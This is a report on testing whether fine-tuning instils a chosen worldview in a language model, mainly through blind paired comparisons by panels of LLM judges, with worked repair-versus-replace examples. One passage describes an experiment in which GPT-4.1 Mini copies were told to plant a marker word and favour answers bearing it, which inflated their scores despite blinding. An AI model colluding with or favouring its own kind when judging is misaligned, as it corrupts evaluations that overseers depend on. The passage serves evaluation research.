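# Blind paired judging by panels of language models as a measure of worldview alignment

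## What is compared, and what worldview alignment means

Blind paired judging tests whether extra training has given a language model a particular outlook on the world. A developer further trains an existing chat model on text that expresses certain beliefs and values, then puts the same value-laden questions to the original model and the further-trained one. Several other language models see both answers to each question, without the names of the models that wrote them, and pick the one that better fits the intended outlook. The share of picks that goes to the further-trained model serves as evidence that the training worked.

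### One comparison from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants a chat model that favours mending things over replacing them, and describes this outlook in two sentences: "Keep things in use. Repair before you replace, even when a new one would be more convenient." One test question is what the owner of a broken nine-year-old washing machine should do if the repair costs 200 euros and a new machine costs 350.

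The original model's answer recommends buying a new machine, on the rule of thumb that a repair costing more than half the price of a new one is rarely worth it. The further-trained model's answer recommends getting a second quote and then repairing the machine, and adds that a machine of that age may have years left. A script removes the models' names, labels the answers A and B in random order, and sends them to a third model together with the question and the written outlook. The third model replies that B fits the outlook better, because B puts repair first although buying would be simpler. The script looks up which model wrote B and records a win for the further-trained model.

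Worldview alignment here means how far a model's answers express a specified set of beliefs and values, whether or not those values are good. The third model was not asked which answer gave better advice, and the owner who follows B may well lose money.

With three more questions and two more judge models, there are four questions with three verdicts each, or twelve verdicts in total. If the further-trained model wins eight, loses two and ties two, and a tie counts as half a win, its win rate is (8 + ½ × 2) / 12, or 75%. Real tests use more questions. closestfriend's *Brie Llama 3.2 3B*, the public description of a small model tuned for philosophy and creative writing, reports a test with 57 prompts.

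The starting model is the model before tuning, and the tuned model is the model after it. The value statement, called a constitution in some papers, is the written outlook. A judge is a language model that compares or grades answers, and a panel is a group of judges whose verdicts the tester combines. The comparison is blind because the tester does not tell the judge which model wrote which answer.

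### Two meanings of "base model"

Developers who publish such tests often write "base model" for what this report calls the "starting model". The model description by closestfriend lists as its "Base Model" a version of Llama 3.2 that Meta had already trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation. *What If Chain-of-Thought Is Not Enough?* (2026) likewise uses "non-fine-tuned base models" for the models before its own fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts). Elsewhere, as in Zheng, Chiang and colleagues' *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), "base model" means a pretrained model, one that has learned only to predict text and has had no training as an assistant.

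The two meanings lead to very different tests. A pretrained model continues text, so when given a question it may repeat itself or drift off topic. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, grade answers out of ten. The pretrained LLaMA-7B averaged 2.74. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 chatbot conversations, which taught it no particular outlook, the same model averaged 5.95. Almost any tuning that teaches a pretrained model to answer properly will therefore win comparisons, whatever values it teaches. If the starting model can already chat, most of that advantage is gone, and a win is better evidence about the content of the tuning.

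The starting model may already hold the target outlook. *Assert, don't describe*, a study of how the writing style of training texts affects a model's stances, reports that the models it tested leaned strongly towards the desired answer before any fine-tuning, so it mostly measured how well each round of tuning preserved that lean. If the researchers had looked only at the tuned models, they might have credited the tuning with a stance that was there from the start.

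### Picking a winner and grading one answer

A judge can also work on one answer at a time. In the washing-machine case the tester would send the repair answer alone, ask how well it fits the value statement on a scale from one to ten, and do the same for the other answer in a separate call. Zheng and colleagues distinguished this single-answer grading from pairwise comparison, in which the judge receives both answers and names the better one or declares a tie. (They had a third mode, in which the judge also gets a model solution. It suits mathematics, and is of little use where no correct answer exists.)

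*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) notes that pairwise comparison has become the usual choice. The argument for it is that a judge sees small differences when comparing two answers side by side, but may give both the same grade when scoring them separately. Absolute grades are also likely to shift when the tester changes judges. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, describe pairwise verdicts as more stable than absolute grades.

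However, comparing answers side by side also exposes irrelevant differences. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering, and asked again. Averaged over four open-weight judges, about 35% of pairwise preferences flipped. When the judges graded the answers separately, the preference implied by the grades flipped in only 9% of cases. They also gave the judges pairs of answers that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well, and asked only about the formatting. Separate grades were identical for 85 to 93% of these pairs. When the judges compared the answers directly, they declared a tie for 2 to 7% of the pairs, although the instructions allowed ties. These experiments tested judgments of general quality and formatting, not values. The problem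 could be worse with values, since an assertive tone is easy to mistake for conviction.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, also found this gap. Two OpenAI judges compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times each and also graded every answer separately. On a ten-point scale, the average grades of the two answers differed by 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, and neither difference was statistically significant overall. The judges still picked winners when comparing pairs, but on average 13.6% of a judge's verdicts disagreed with that judge's majority verdict on the pair. This was a hard case, because Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched answers and used two small, older judges. But a tuned model and its starting model can easily produce closely matched answers too.

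A pairwise verdict records which answer wins but not by how much. A tuned model whose answers always lean very slightly towards repair can therefore reach the same win rate as one whose answers reject replacement outright. Grading each answer separately as well would help to distinguish the two models, and this method need not be less reliable. When Zheng and colleagues excluded ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, whether it compared answers in pairs or graded them separately.

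### Where model judges and panels come from

Human raters are slow and expensive, so Zheng and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could substitute for them. They wrote 80 two-part questions, collected answers from six models, and gathered about 3,000 votes from 58 raters, mostly graduate students. GPT-4's pairwise verdicts matched a human's 85% of the time, a figure that much of the later practice relies on. Two humans matched each other 81% of the time.

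Those percentages cover only the comparisons in which both sides picked a winner, 859 out of 1,343 for GPT-4 and the humans. The rest were ties, or cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. With these included, agreement falls to 66% between GPT-4 and humans and 63% between humans, compared with 33% for random voting. Agreement also rose with the gap between the two models, from about 70% for models of similar strength to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. For a chat model and a version tuned from it, agreement would probably be nearer the lower end. The raters were also judging helpfulness. Zheng and colleagues expected that judges could assess honesty and harmlessness if given different instructions, but they did not test this, and judging fit to a worldview is even further from what they tested.

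A year later, *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared a panel of three smaller models from different developers (Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5) with GPT-4 as a single judge. On three collections of factual questions, the panel agreed with human annotators more closely than GPT-4 did. The gap was widest on Natural Questions, where the panel's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, with a maximum of 1) was 0.763 and GPT-4's was 0.627. In a test built on head-to-head comparisons, the panel's ranking of chat models correlated at 0.917 with a ranking from human votes, compared with 0.817 for GPT-4's ranking. The panel also cost seven to eight times less to run than GPT-4.

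The panel outperformed GPT-4 partly because GPT-4 had been given a poor prompt. When Verga and colleagues told GPT-4 not to overthink, its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725. Most of their material also had a reference answer, so the judges were deciding whether an answer was right, a much narrower task than deciding whether it expresses a worldview. They tried only a few panels and left open how to choose the members. That choice matters because three judges who all make the same mistakes do not provide three independent opinions. Panels have since become more common, but in *RoPoLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky say that in-depth studies of their statistical behaviour are still scarce.

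### Three things "worldview alignment" can mean

In the washing-machine example, alignment meant fit to a written value statement. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) uses the same sense, with judges that compare answers against a constitution without being told which model wrote each one. Other researchers use similar words for two quite different properties.

One is consistency, which *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) measures with about 115,000 pairs of prompts drawn from Wikipedia's sections on controversies. In one pair, the first prompt asks a model to explain why sweatshops are a net harm to workers, and the second asks the same model to explain why they are a necessary part of development. A judge scores the agreement between the two answers from −2 to +2, and the model's consistency score is the average, rescaled from 0 to 100. A model that argues whichever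 side the prompt requests scores low. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 25. Two refusals count as full agreement, which raises the scores of models that refuse often. The judge does not compare the answers with any statement of values, and Gupta and colleagues point out that a model can score high while holding values that many people find undesirable.

*VAL-Bench* compares two answers from one model under opposed prompts. A blind comparison uses answers from two models to the same prompt, so it can miss inconsistency within a model. The invented tuned model might win all of its repair questions and then, when a user asks it to explain why mending appliances is a waste of time, argue fluently for scrapping them. Including opposed framings in the question set would let the judge see such answers, but each verdict would still rank the tuned model's answer against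 the starting model's rather than compare the tuned model's two answers with each other.

The other property is a match to the views of some human population. *LKValues* (2026), a project on aligning models with the values of Sri Lankan society, takes its target from a survey, and its pilot showed how much such a target depends on the way questions are asked. Many respondents rated "political freedom" as not very important when the question used that term, but endorsed it more strongly when it came up in a concrete scenario. The project attributed the difference to unfamiliarity with the term rather than rejection of the value.

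Paired judging can measure this kind of alignment only indirectly. Somebody has to condense the survey into a value statement, which removes the disagreement within the population, and the judge then measures fit to that statement. If 60% of people favour repair and 40% favour buying new, a model that matched them would have to reflect the split, but a judge given a statement in favour of repair will reward a model that always recommends repair.

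A paired test directly measures which of two models fits a written statement more closely. The result is only relative, so both models may be close to the statement or both may be far from it.

### Asking the model directly

A questionnaire can measure a model's position, which a comparison does not. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026), the fullest recent attempt, gave two psychological surveys to eight models from six developers. In the first, the model rates eighteen statements, such as "Most things in life are kind of boring", on a six-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The ratings yield four scores, for how good, safe, enticing and alive the world seems. This survey has norms from a self-selected, mostly American sample of 5,171 adults. The second survey has 42 multiple-choice questions covering 119 positions on subjects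 such as human nature, truth, authority and the purpose of life, and has no human norms.

Each model answered each survey ten times, one question per call, with no memory of its earlier answers. As a group, the models scored below the human average on all four scales, and furthest below it on whether the world is alive. On the second survey, they agreed unanimously on 53 of the 119 positions. The answers were fairly steady. Two runs of the same model chose different options 13% of the time, compared with 22% for runs of two different models. Rewording the eighteen statements hardly changed the scores.

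One part of the study compares a model before and after tuning. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave the first survey to the pretrained Llama 3.1 70B, which they call the base model, and to the chat model that Meta made from it. The pretrained model's scores resembled those of people on three of the scales (good, safe and alive) and were slightly lower on enticing. The chat model scored significantly lower on the first three scales and no differently on enticing. Meta's training apparently made the model's stated view of the world bleaker, though nobody is known to have intended this. A judge given a value statement about repair could miss such a change, because its instructions concern something else. However, the finding rests on one pair of models. The pretrained model also lacks a chat format and received its questions as a plain transcript, which may explain some of the difference in scores.

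Survey answers also don't establish what a model will write when a user brings it a real problem. Lopez-Sola and colleagues list as a limitation that it remains to be investigated whether the stated positions guide behaviour in other contexts. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, tested a version of this question on five small open models. They had each model choose between two actions in everyday moral dilemmas and inferred from the choices which values it favoured. They then had it write five, ten or twenty arguments per dilemma, strongest values first, and inferred its values again from the order. The two sets of values correlated only weakly. The difference between the two methods may explain some of that weakness, and models of that size are well behind current ones. But values inferred from long answers with different numbers of arguments also agreed poorly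 with one another, so in paired judging, a win rate from answers of one length may not hold for answers of another.

Context also changes survey answers. In the study by Lopez-Sola and colleagues, telling a model that it was a tax accountant barely changed its ratings of the world but changed some of its positions on the second survey. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 42 questions of that survey when they came on their own, but declined all 42 when they followed a long conversation between two copies of itself. Those refusals are missing data in a questionnaire, but in a blind comparison the judge must decide whether a refusal fits the value statement better than the other model's response.

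## Choosing the value statement, the questions and the baseline

A win rate of 75% means little on its own because it depends on the instruction the judges received, the questions the two models answered, and the baseline the tuned model competed against. The tester chooses all three before judging starts, and a different choice can turn the same tuned model from a clear winner into a loser.

### The instruction to the judge

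The tuned model can win or lose with the same answer, depending on which question the judge is asked. If a judge is asked "Which answer is better?" about the two washing-machine answers, it may well pick A, because a new machine comes with a guarantee and the repair may not last. If the same judge is asked "Which answer fits this value statement better?", it picks B, the tuned model's answer, as before, and it would do so even if B's advice were plainly bad.

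*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) uses a typical general instruction, telling the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, level of detail and "ethicality". Only the last criterion is close to a question of worldview, and the judge has to apply its own ethics to assess it. A tuned model could win under such an instruction without any change in its values, for example because its training examples were well written.

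Even with a value statement, the wording of the question can lead judges to consider general quality. One prompt in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) supplies a constitution and asks which response is "better overall", with adherence to the principles as something to consider. A judge could notice that B puts repair first and still choose A as better overall. It is safer to ask only about fit with the value statement and to add that the quality of the advice does not matter.

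A second prompt in the same work has the judge vote on each rule separately, so the tester can see which rules account for the wins. Suppose the statement about repair also said, "Never talk anyone into spending more than they need to." B would win on the rules about repair but might lose on the one about money, and a single overall verdict would hide this conflict within the tester's statement. The drawback is that the prompt lets the judge answer "None" only if a rule cannot apply to either text, so the judge must also vote on rules that barely separate the two answers.

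Judges do not follow even a clear criterion equally well in both directions. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) gave judges from the Qwen3 family pairs of answers together with a stated criterion. Sometimes the criterion favoured the answer that most people prefer, and sometimes the less popular one. The judges could handle both, but they were consistently less accurate when the criterion went against majority taste. The paper's explanation is that the judges' own training had built in the preferences of the crowd. A test of an unpopular worldview would then tend to understate the tuned model's success, and a test of a popular one would tend to overstate it. (A judge's agreement with an answer can have a similar effect.)

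### Everyday questions and staged dilemmas

A dilemma such as a runaway trolley that will kill either one person or five forces a choice, so a judge can easily see which side each model took. But Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Moral preferences of LLMs under directed contextual influence*, found that added context often shifted models' choices significantly, even when it was only superficially relevant. They gave models trolley-style decisions about whom to save and added context in matched versions that differed only in which group they favoured. A win rate from bare dilemmas may therefore not hold once a user adds a few sentences of background.

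A model can answer an everyday question without considering the value at all. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) measured how often models bring religion into answers to ordinary ethical questions. On a scale where 0 means no religious content and 1 means some, the models averaged 0.084. According to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026), people considered religion relevant to answers about grief and loss 59% of the time, while models mentioned it 16% of the time. The figures were 55% and 10% for questions about family, parenting and forgiveness, and 45% and 5% for ethical questions, such as whether one may lie to a friend.

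Given these numbers, a paired test of a religious worldview is easy to win. If the starting model almost never mentions faith, a tuned model that adds one sentence about prayer to each answer will probably win nearly every comparison, even if its outlook is otherwise barely religious.

With other values, the starting model has little room to improve. In *Assert, don't describe*, both models chose between two ready-made answers to each of 50 questions about animal welfare, and before any tuning each favoured the pro-animal answer 48 times. A New York University lab reports on its page *Recent Work* that most of the seven well-known chat models it examined consistently put liberal-leaning values first, especially care and fairness. A developer who tunes a model towards those values may be comparing two answers that take the same side, which would leave the judge to decide on emphasis.

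Testers may want to drop questions on which the starting model already scores full marks. They can find these in advance by having a judge grade that model's answers on their own against the value statement. If they drop any, they should generate fresh answers to the remaining questions for the real test. Some of the starting model's low grades will be due to chance, and reusing those answers would inflate the tuned model's win rate.

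### Questions near to the training text and far from it

*Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (De Bernardis, 2026) shows how much the topic of the questions matters. De Bernardis fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model, on astronomy and natural philosophy from before Copernicus, including works by Ptolemy and Aristotle. The test had 112 unfinished sentences, 28 in each of four categories, and each model completed every sentence five times. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled each completion separately, with no paired comparison. One label recorded whether the text placed the Earth at the centre (geocentric), and another whether it explained things by premodern means such as celestial spheres and epicycles.

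| Category of prompt | Geocentric, before tuning | Geocentric, after | Premodern explanation, before | Premodern explanation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 12.9% | 26.4% | 37.1% | 85.0% |
| Declarative | 15.0% | 21.4% | 44.3% | 79.2% |
| Questions | 5.7% | 14.3% | 38.5% | 90.0% |
| General | 0.0% | 1.4% | 3.6% | 7.1% |

A tester who used only the astronomy prompts would report that geocentric answers had doubled. With only the general prompts, the same tester would find almost no change. The average over all four categories depends on how many prompts of each kind the tester happened to write. (Scores in EigenBench also change with the question set.)

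The wording of the prompts mattered too. De Bernardis wrote them in an old-fashioned, scholastic style, for example "Concerning the seeming retrogression of the planets, it must be said that". The untuned model already answered about a third of them with premodern explanations. De Bernardis therefore limits the findings to behaviour in a historical setting that the prompts helped create.

Questions for the repair model could start with broken appliances, go on to torn clothes and slow phones, and then reach matters where the outlook might apply less literally, such as a neglected friendship or a plan to demolish an old town hall. The set should also include some questions where repair is irrelevant, such as how to cook lentils. A model that praises mending in a lentil recipe has picked up a verbal habit, and a judge who looks only for fit to the statement will reward that habit. The tester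 should report a separate win rate for each group of questions.

### Refusals and answers that take no side

Suppose the starting model declines 20 of 100 questions and the tuned model answers all of them. Each model wins 40 of the 80 questions that both answer. If the judge counts every refusal as a failure to fit the value statement, the tuned model's win rate is 60%. If the tester drops the refused questions or scores them as ties, it is 50%. The extra ten points come from the tuned model's greater willingness to answer, which many kinds of tuning could produce.

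The value statement should say how to treat neutral answers, since some worldviews call for restraint on some questions. The technology company Gloo does this in a benchmark that grades single answers for their fit to a Christian worldview. Gloo's *Your AI Has a Worldview. We Measured It* lists biblical grounding, theological coherence and "respect for appropriate neutrality when needed" among the qualities it rewards. The 19 models Gloo tested scored from the low 50s to the high 70s out of 100. A model can earn credit by expressing the worldview or by staying neutral when appropriate, and the overall score combines the two.

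A rule for refusals only works if the judge can recognise them. Gupta and colleagues tested the judge for *VAL-Bench*, Google's Gemma 3 27B, on pairs of answers in which a model had deliberately declined to take a position but still made some general remarks. The judge flagged 85% of these answers as refusals, while human annotators flagged every answer in a sample of 50 pairs. With an earlier version of the prompt, the judge had caught only about half. A tester can avoid most of this problem by identifying refusals in a separate step and reporting each model's refusal rate alongside its win rate.

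### Testing a stance with opposed prompts

Opposed prompts like those in *VAL-Bench* can test whether a model keeps its stance when the user argues against it. Gupta and colleagues had a model write both requests for each issue, and a tester can have similar pairs written about the target worldview. The answering model can go along with a request, reject its premise or decline.

The consistency score is 25 × (average agreement + 2). Suppose a tester writes ten such pairs about repairing and replacing things. The starting model argues both sides in six pairs (−2 each), gives mixed results in two (0 each) and holds one position in two (+2 each), so its average is −0.8 and its score is 30. If the tuned model holds one position in six pairs, gives mixed results in two and argues both sides in two, its average is 0.8 and its score is 70. The gain suggests tuning did more than change the model's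 default answer.

Consistency does not show which position a model held, so the tester can also have the panel compare just the answers to the hostile prompts against the value statement. If a tuned model has a high win rate on friendly questions but a low one on hostile questions, it abandons its outlook under pressure from users.

Gupta and colleagues also found that models were more consistent on widely known issues than on obscure ones. The difference held even for GPT-5-chat and DeepSeek-R1, which hardly ever refused, so refusals do not explain it. Gupta and colleagues suspect that developers' training data concentrates on prominent issues. A tester who uses only famous controversies will probably overestimate how firmly a model holds its views on other issues.

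Their judge was usable but not exact. It gave an average score of 81.5 to pairs built to be fully consistent, while human annotators gave 99 to a sample. For pairs built to be inconsistent, the judge's score was 8.1 and the annotators' was 3. Because the judge's scores are less extreme than the annotators', a real difference between a starting model and a tuned one may look smaller than it is.

### The starting model as it stands

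The simplest baseline for the tuned model is the same model before tuning. A win over this baseline shows that the training as a whole moved the answers towards the value statement, but not which part of the training did so. The tuning may also have changed tone, length and willingness to answer.

*Bioalignment* (Northen and Wang, 2026) used only this baseline. It aimed to make models rate biological solutions to engineering problems more highly, and fine-tuned two small chat models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B, on extracts from biology papers. The full corpus had 6,636 papers and about 22 million tokens (words or pieces of words), but the main results come from a quarter of it or less. Each of the 50 test questions described an engineering problem and listed six possible sources of ideas, three biological and three synthetic. To find a light material stronger than carbon fibre, for instance,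 one could study the club of the mantis shrimp or screen candidates by computer simulation. The model estimated each option's probability of success.

Northen and Wang computed the score without a judge, by subtracting the average probability for the synthetic options from the average for the biological ones. Llama's score rose from −0.141 to −0.009 and Qwen's from −0.111 to −0.057, both statistically significant changes. Scores moved in the intended direction in all four fields of engineering in the test. That is weaker evidence of a general change in outlook than it seems, because Northen and Wang had selected the training papers for themes close to the test questions, such as biomimetic materials and bio-inspired algorithms.

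Llama ended up near zero, but that would also happen if tuning had only made its estimates less distinct. Some other runs count against that explanation, since training on the whole corpus brought Llama to +0.032. But the format of the text also mattered, since Llama scored −0.008 after training on plain extracts and +0.102 after training only on questions and answers made from the papers. That difference of 0.110 is close to Llama's improvement of 0.132 in the main result. Without a version trained on questions and answers about another subject, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the biology. Northen and Wang note that they don't know how the stated probabilities relate to real decisions.

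Comparing tuned models with the starting model also reveals losses that a comparison between two tuned models would hide. In *Assert, don't describe*, Jasmine Brazilek and Harper Dunn tuned models on sets of 100 short passages about animals. The sets came in matched pairs that differed in one feature of style, such as the presence of emotional words. Instead of using judges, Brazilek and Dunn measured how much more likely each model was to produce the pro-animal answer than the alternative, averaged per token on a logarithmic scale. Llama 3.2 1B scored higher after training on emotional passages (0.656) than on the unemotional versions (0.485), but the untuned model scored 0.774, so both sets had weakened an existing preference. Only three of the ten features, including explicit moral vocabulary (0.891), raised Llama's score above its starting point.

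closestfriend's *Brie Llama 3B* did use paired judging against a baseline. The training set consisted of 1,213 examples by a single author, and closestfriend used it to tune several starting models. With 57 prompts and a panel of four judges in 2026, the version made from Qwen 2.5 3B won 78.9% of its comparisons and the version made from Llama 3.2 3B won 64.7%. Chance could account for part of that gap with so few prompts. Still, the same training text can earn quite different win rates depending on the model it starts from, so a win rate describes a pair of models and says little about the training text alone.

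### The starting model with the value statement in its prompt

Pasting a value statement into a chat model's instructions takes almost no effort. If a tuned model beats the plain starting model but only draws with the prompted one, tuning has achieved about as much as a paragraph of instructions would. A win over the prompted model shows that tuning added something the prompt could not.

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) compared tuning with prompting. They trained three small chat models to adopt eleven characters, including sarcastic, loving and secretly malicious ones, each defined by a constitution of about ten first-person statements. A stronger model with the constitution in its prompt wrote the answers that the smaller models learned to prefer. The smaller models then wrote reflections and conversations in character and were trained on those too. The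 trained characters held up better than prompted ones when users tried to break the role, and their answers were more coherent and realistic.

Their main measure compared traits within one model, rather than the answers of two models. The model received two adjectives, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and adopted one without saying which. A judge then guessed its choice. From 25,000 such answers they ranked about 150 traits for each model. The three models' rankings correlated at 0.44 on average before training and 0.87 afterwards, so the constitutions had moved quite different models towards the same characters.

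Maiya and colleagues also say that their training changes manner more than content. In their example, when a user asks where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic and poetic versions of Llama all decline to help, but in different ways. That is the intended result when training a character, but it would be a warning sign when training a worldview, because a judge might reward the warm tone of an answer whose position had not changed.

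The prompted model has an unfair advantage because its prompt contains the statement the judge applies, so it can repeat phrases from it ("repair before you replace") in every answer. A tester can reduce this advantage by giving the model a paraphrase and keeping the original for the judge. If the tuned model still loses, it may still be useful, since it needs no prompt and its outlook may be harder to change through argument. But then the tester should measure how well the outlook holds up under argument rather than cite the win rate against the plain starting model.

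### The starting model tuned on neutral text

The most demanding comparison uses a second tuned model as the baseline. The tester trains the same starting model on text that matches the real training text in length, format and tone but lacks the target values. The judges then compare the two tuned models' answers. If the model trained on the real text wins, that is good evidence that the values in the text caused the win, because style should affect both models' results about equally.

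In the cosmology experiment, the share of answers with premodern explanations rose from 35% to 65% after tuning on the old astronomy texts, and the share that placed the Earth at the centre rose from 8% to 16%. De Bernardis also calculated the geocentric share among only the answers with premodern explanations, which was 24.3% before tuning and 23.5% after. The tuned model gave premodern explanations more often, but those answers were no more likely to be geocentric. One of its answers is written in period prose but attributes the Sun's yearly path through the zodiac to "the motion of the earth".

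Stance did change somewhat. Answers with a moving Earth or a central Sun fell from 21% to 3%, mostly replaced by answers with no clear position. The two labels also overlap, since premodern machinery usually belongs to an Earth-centred system, but a stricter definition of both gave the same pattern. In a smaller model that De Bernardis trained from scratch, tuning on the same corpus made geocentric answers rarer (from 3.3% to 1.9%) and vague ones more common. A paired judge with a geocentric value statement could easily mistake spheres and epicycles for geocentric belief, and award the tuned model far more wins than its stated positions justify.

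Brazilek and Dunn had a similar problem with an earlier measure, which tested how well the tuned models predicted text about animal welfare. Moral vocabulary seemed to have a strong effect, but the effect almost vanished when they rewrote the passages so that both versions contained nearly the same animal-welfare words. The models had learned the vocabulary and not the stance, so *Assert, don't describe* relies on answers that share most of their words.

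Their passages also suggest how to write a neutral control. One passage describes a "moral duty" to free animals trapped in ventilation shafts, and its partner describes a "protocol" for doing so. The topic and length stay the same, but the moral claim is removed. For the repair model, the tester could rewrite essays in praise of mending as equally lively essays about how people mend things and choose new ones, without recommending either. Essays by the same writer about gardening would be easier to find, but a model trained on them would lack practice with the topic as well as the value, so the repair model could win because it knows more about washing machines.

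*Beyond Creed* (Zhang, 2026) shows how a matched control can change a conclusion. Zhang wrote the same core safety rules in four ways and tuned chat models from three families on each. One version presented the rules as a creed that the model holds, and another added a passage in which the model affirms this worldview as part of its identity. A matched version without any identity language did best on a standard set of harmful requests. If Zhang had compared the creed version only with untuned models, any improvement might have seemed to come from the creed.

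Models tuned on related texts could serve as controls for one another. For a project called *Six Llamas*, the New York University lab behind *Recent Work* fine-tuned six models on about 100 million tokens of religious texts to study the religious grounding of ethical reasoning. With models like these, a tester could compare one tuned on one tradition's scriptures with one tuned on another's. Both would have learned solemn, scriptural prose, so a panel applying the first tradition's value statement would have less reason to vote for style alone.

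Suppose the repair model wins 75% of its comparisons with the plain starting model, 55% with the prompted one and 74% with the one tuned on neutral essays. The values in the training text would then explain most of its advantage over the plain model, although a good prompt would have achieved nearly as much. If it won only 52% against the model tuned on neutral essays, most of that advantage would have come from the way the essays were written.

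## Answer order, length and style in a blind comparison

Judges sometimes change a verdict when an answer carries a well-known model's name, and removing the names prevents this. But the order of the answers and their length, layout and prose style can still sway a verdict that should depend only on the value statement.

### What blinding hides

Chang and colleagues call the procedure in *EigenBench* double-blind. They hide the models' names from the judges, and they don't tell the answering models which criteria the judges will apply or that their answers will be judged.

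Neither precaution removes clues from the answers. A chat model may mention its own name or its developer, which a script can find and delete, but writing habits are harder to remove. In a deliberately extreme test, Chang and colleagues told copies of GPT-4.1 Mini to use the word "plebeian" in their answers and to prefer any answer that contained it. The copies' scores rose quickly as more of them were added, although no judge saw a name. A tuned model may also be recognisable by its writing style, even without a planted word.

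### Position bias and random order

Position bias is a judge's tendency to pick an answer because it comes first or second. The usual remedy is to randomise the order so that neither model benefits on average, but individual verdicts can still be wrong, and the errors do not cancel completely.

Suppose a judge picks the first answer in 20% of pairs, regardless of content, and prefers the tuned model in 75% of the rest. With random order, the tuned model wins half of the position-driven verdicts and 75% of the others, so its win rate is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.75, or 70%. Random order favours neither model, but the position-driven verdicts still pull the win rate below the judge's real preference of 75% and towards 50%.

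The draw can also be uneven. If a script flips a coin for each of 57 questions, there is almost a one-in-five chance that one model will come first at least 34 times. A tester can avoid this by putting each model first in half of the questions, or as close to half as an odd number allows.

The size of the order bias depends on the judge. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave seven language models 439 pairs of answers and then sent each pair again in the opposite order. Judges also change some verdicts by chance, so the researchers sent each pair twice in the original order and subtracted the changes that occurred without a swap. After this correction, swapping the answers changed 37 of 100 verdicts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but only 1 to 6 for five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The prompt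 told all seven judges to ignore the order, which was not enough for the older ones.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, also found almost no position bias in five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. However, Soumik measured it with pairs of identical answers, which is an easier test than pairs that differ slightly, because a judge that sees the same text twice can declare a tie.

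In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that judges were less consistent when the answers were more alike. The judges compared six answers to each of 650 questions, two at a time and in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on 7% of pairs when the six answers came from models of very different ability, and on 25% when one model had written all six. GPT-5-Chat's rate rose from 14% to 44%. These inconsistencies reflect chance as well as position bias, and both judges are older than the 2026 models that Lukassen and colleagues tested. But a tuned model and its starting model often write similar answers, so a tester should measure the effect of order rather than assume that a new judge has none.

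### Showing each pair in both orders

To measure the effect of answer order, the tester sends every pair to every judge twice, swapping the answers the second time. This doubles the number of judgments but shows which verdicts depended on the order.

The tester then needs a rule for verdicts that disagree. *EigenBench* changes both verdicts to ties if the judge picks a different model in each order. If the judge picks a model in one order and declares a tie in the other, both verdicts stand. Soumik's stricter rule produces one result per pair, which is a tie unless the judge prefers the same model in both orders.

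Here is what both rules do to one judge's verdicts on four invented questions about repair:

| Question | Verdict with tuned answer first | Verdict with tuned answer second | Only contradictions become ties | Any disagreement becomes a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washing machine | Tuned | Tuned | Tuned, tuned | Tuned |
| Torn coat | Tuned | Starting | Tie, tie | Tie |
| Slow phone | Tuned | Tie | Tuned, tie | Tie |
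| Wobbly chair | Starting | Starting | Starting, starting | Starting |
| **Tuned model's win rate** | 75% | 37.5% | 56.25% | 50% |

A tester who used only one answer order would report 75% or 37.5%, depending on the order. Much of the gap comes from the coat question, where the judge picked whichever answer came first.

Turning the two coat verdicts into ties does not change the win rate if each tie counts as half a win, because the original win and loss also add up to one win. If the tester later drops ties, this rule raises the tuned model's win rate from four of seven decided verdicts (57%) to three of five (60%). Soumik's rule lowers the win rate even when ties count as half a win, because it also discards the preference on the phone question.

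Both rules can erase real preferences. The judge may have slightly preferred the tuned model's advice about the coat, but picked the starting model's answer when it came first because its position bias was stronger. The tie then hides that preference. If the tuned model's answers lean only a little towards repair, many of its wins could disappear in this way. The tester should therefore report contradictions separately from ties that the judge declared. Otherwise, a judge that always picks the first answer, and so tells the tester nothing about the answers, would look the same as one that finds all answers equally fitting, because both produce a win rate of 50%.

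Some of these weak preferences can be preserved if judges return probabilities, which can be averaged over both orders. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which give a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text. If such a judge gives the tuned answer about the coat a 90% probability when it comes first and 30% when it comes second, the average of 60% still shows a slight preference. The correction matters more for these models than for recent language models, because swapping the answers changed 8 to 24 of 100 verdicts beyond chance. Averaging over both orders changed their accuracy by −0.2 to +3.8 percentage points.

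### Reflecting on each answer before choosing

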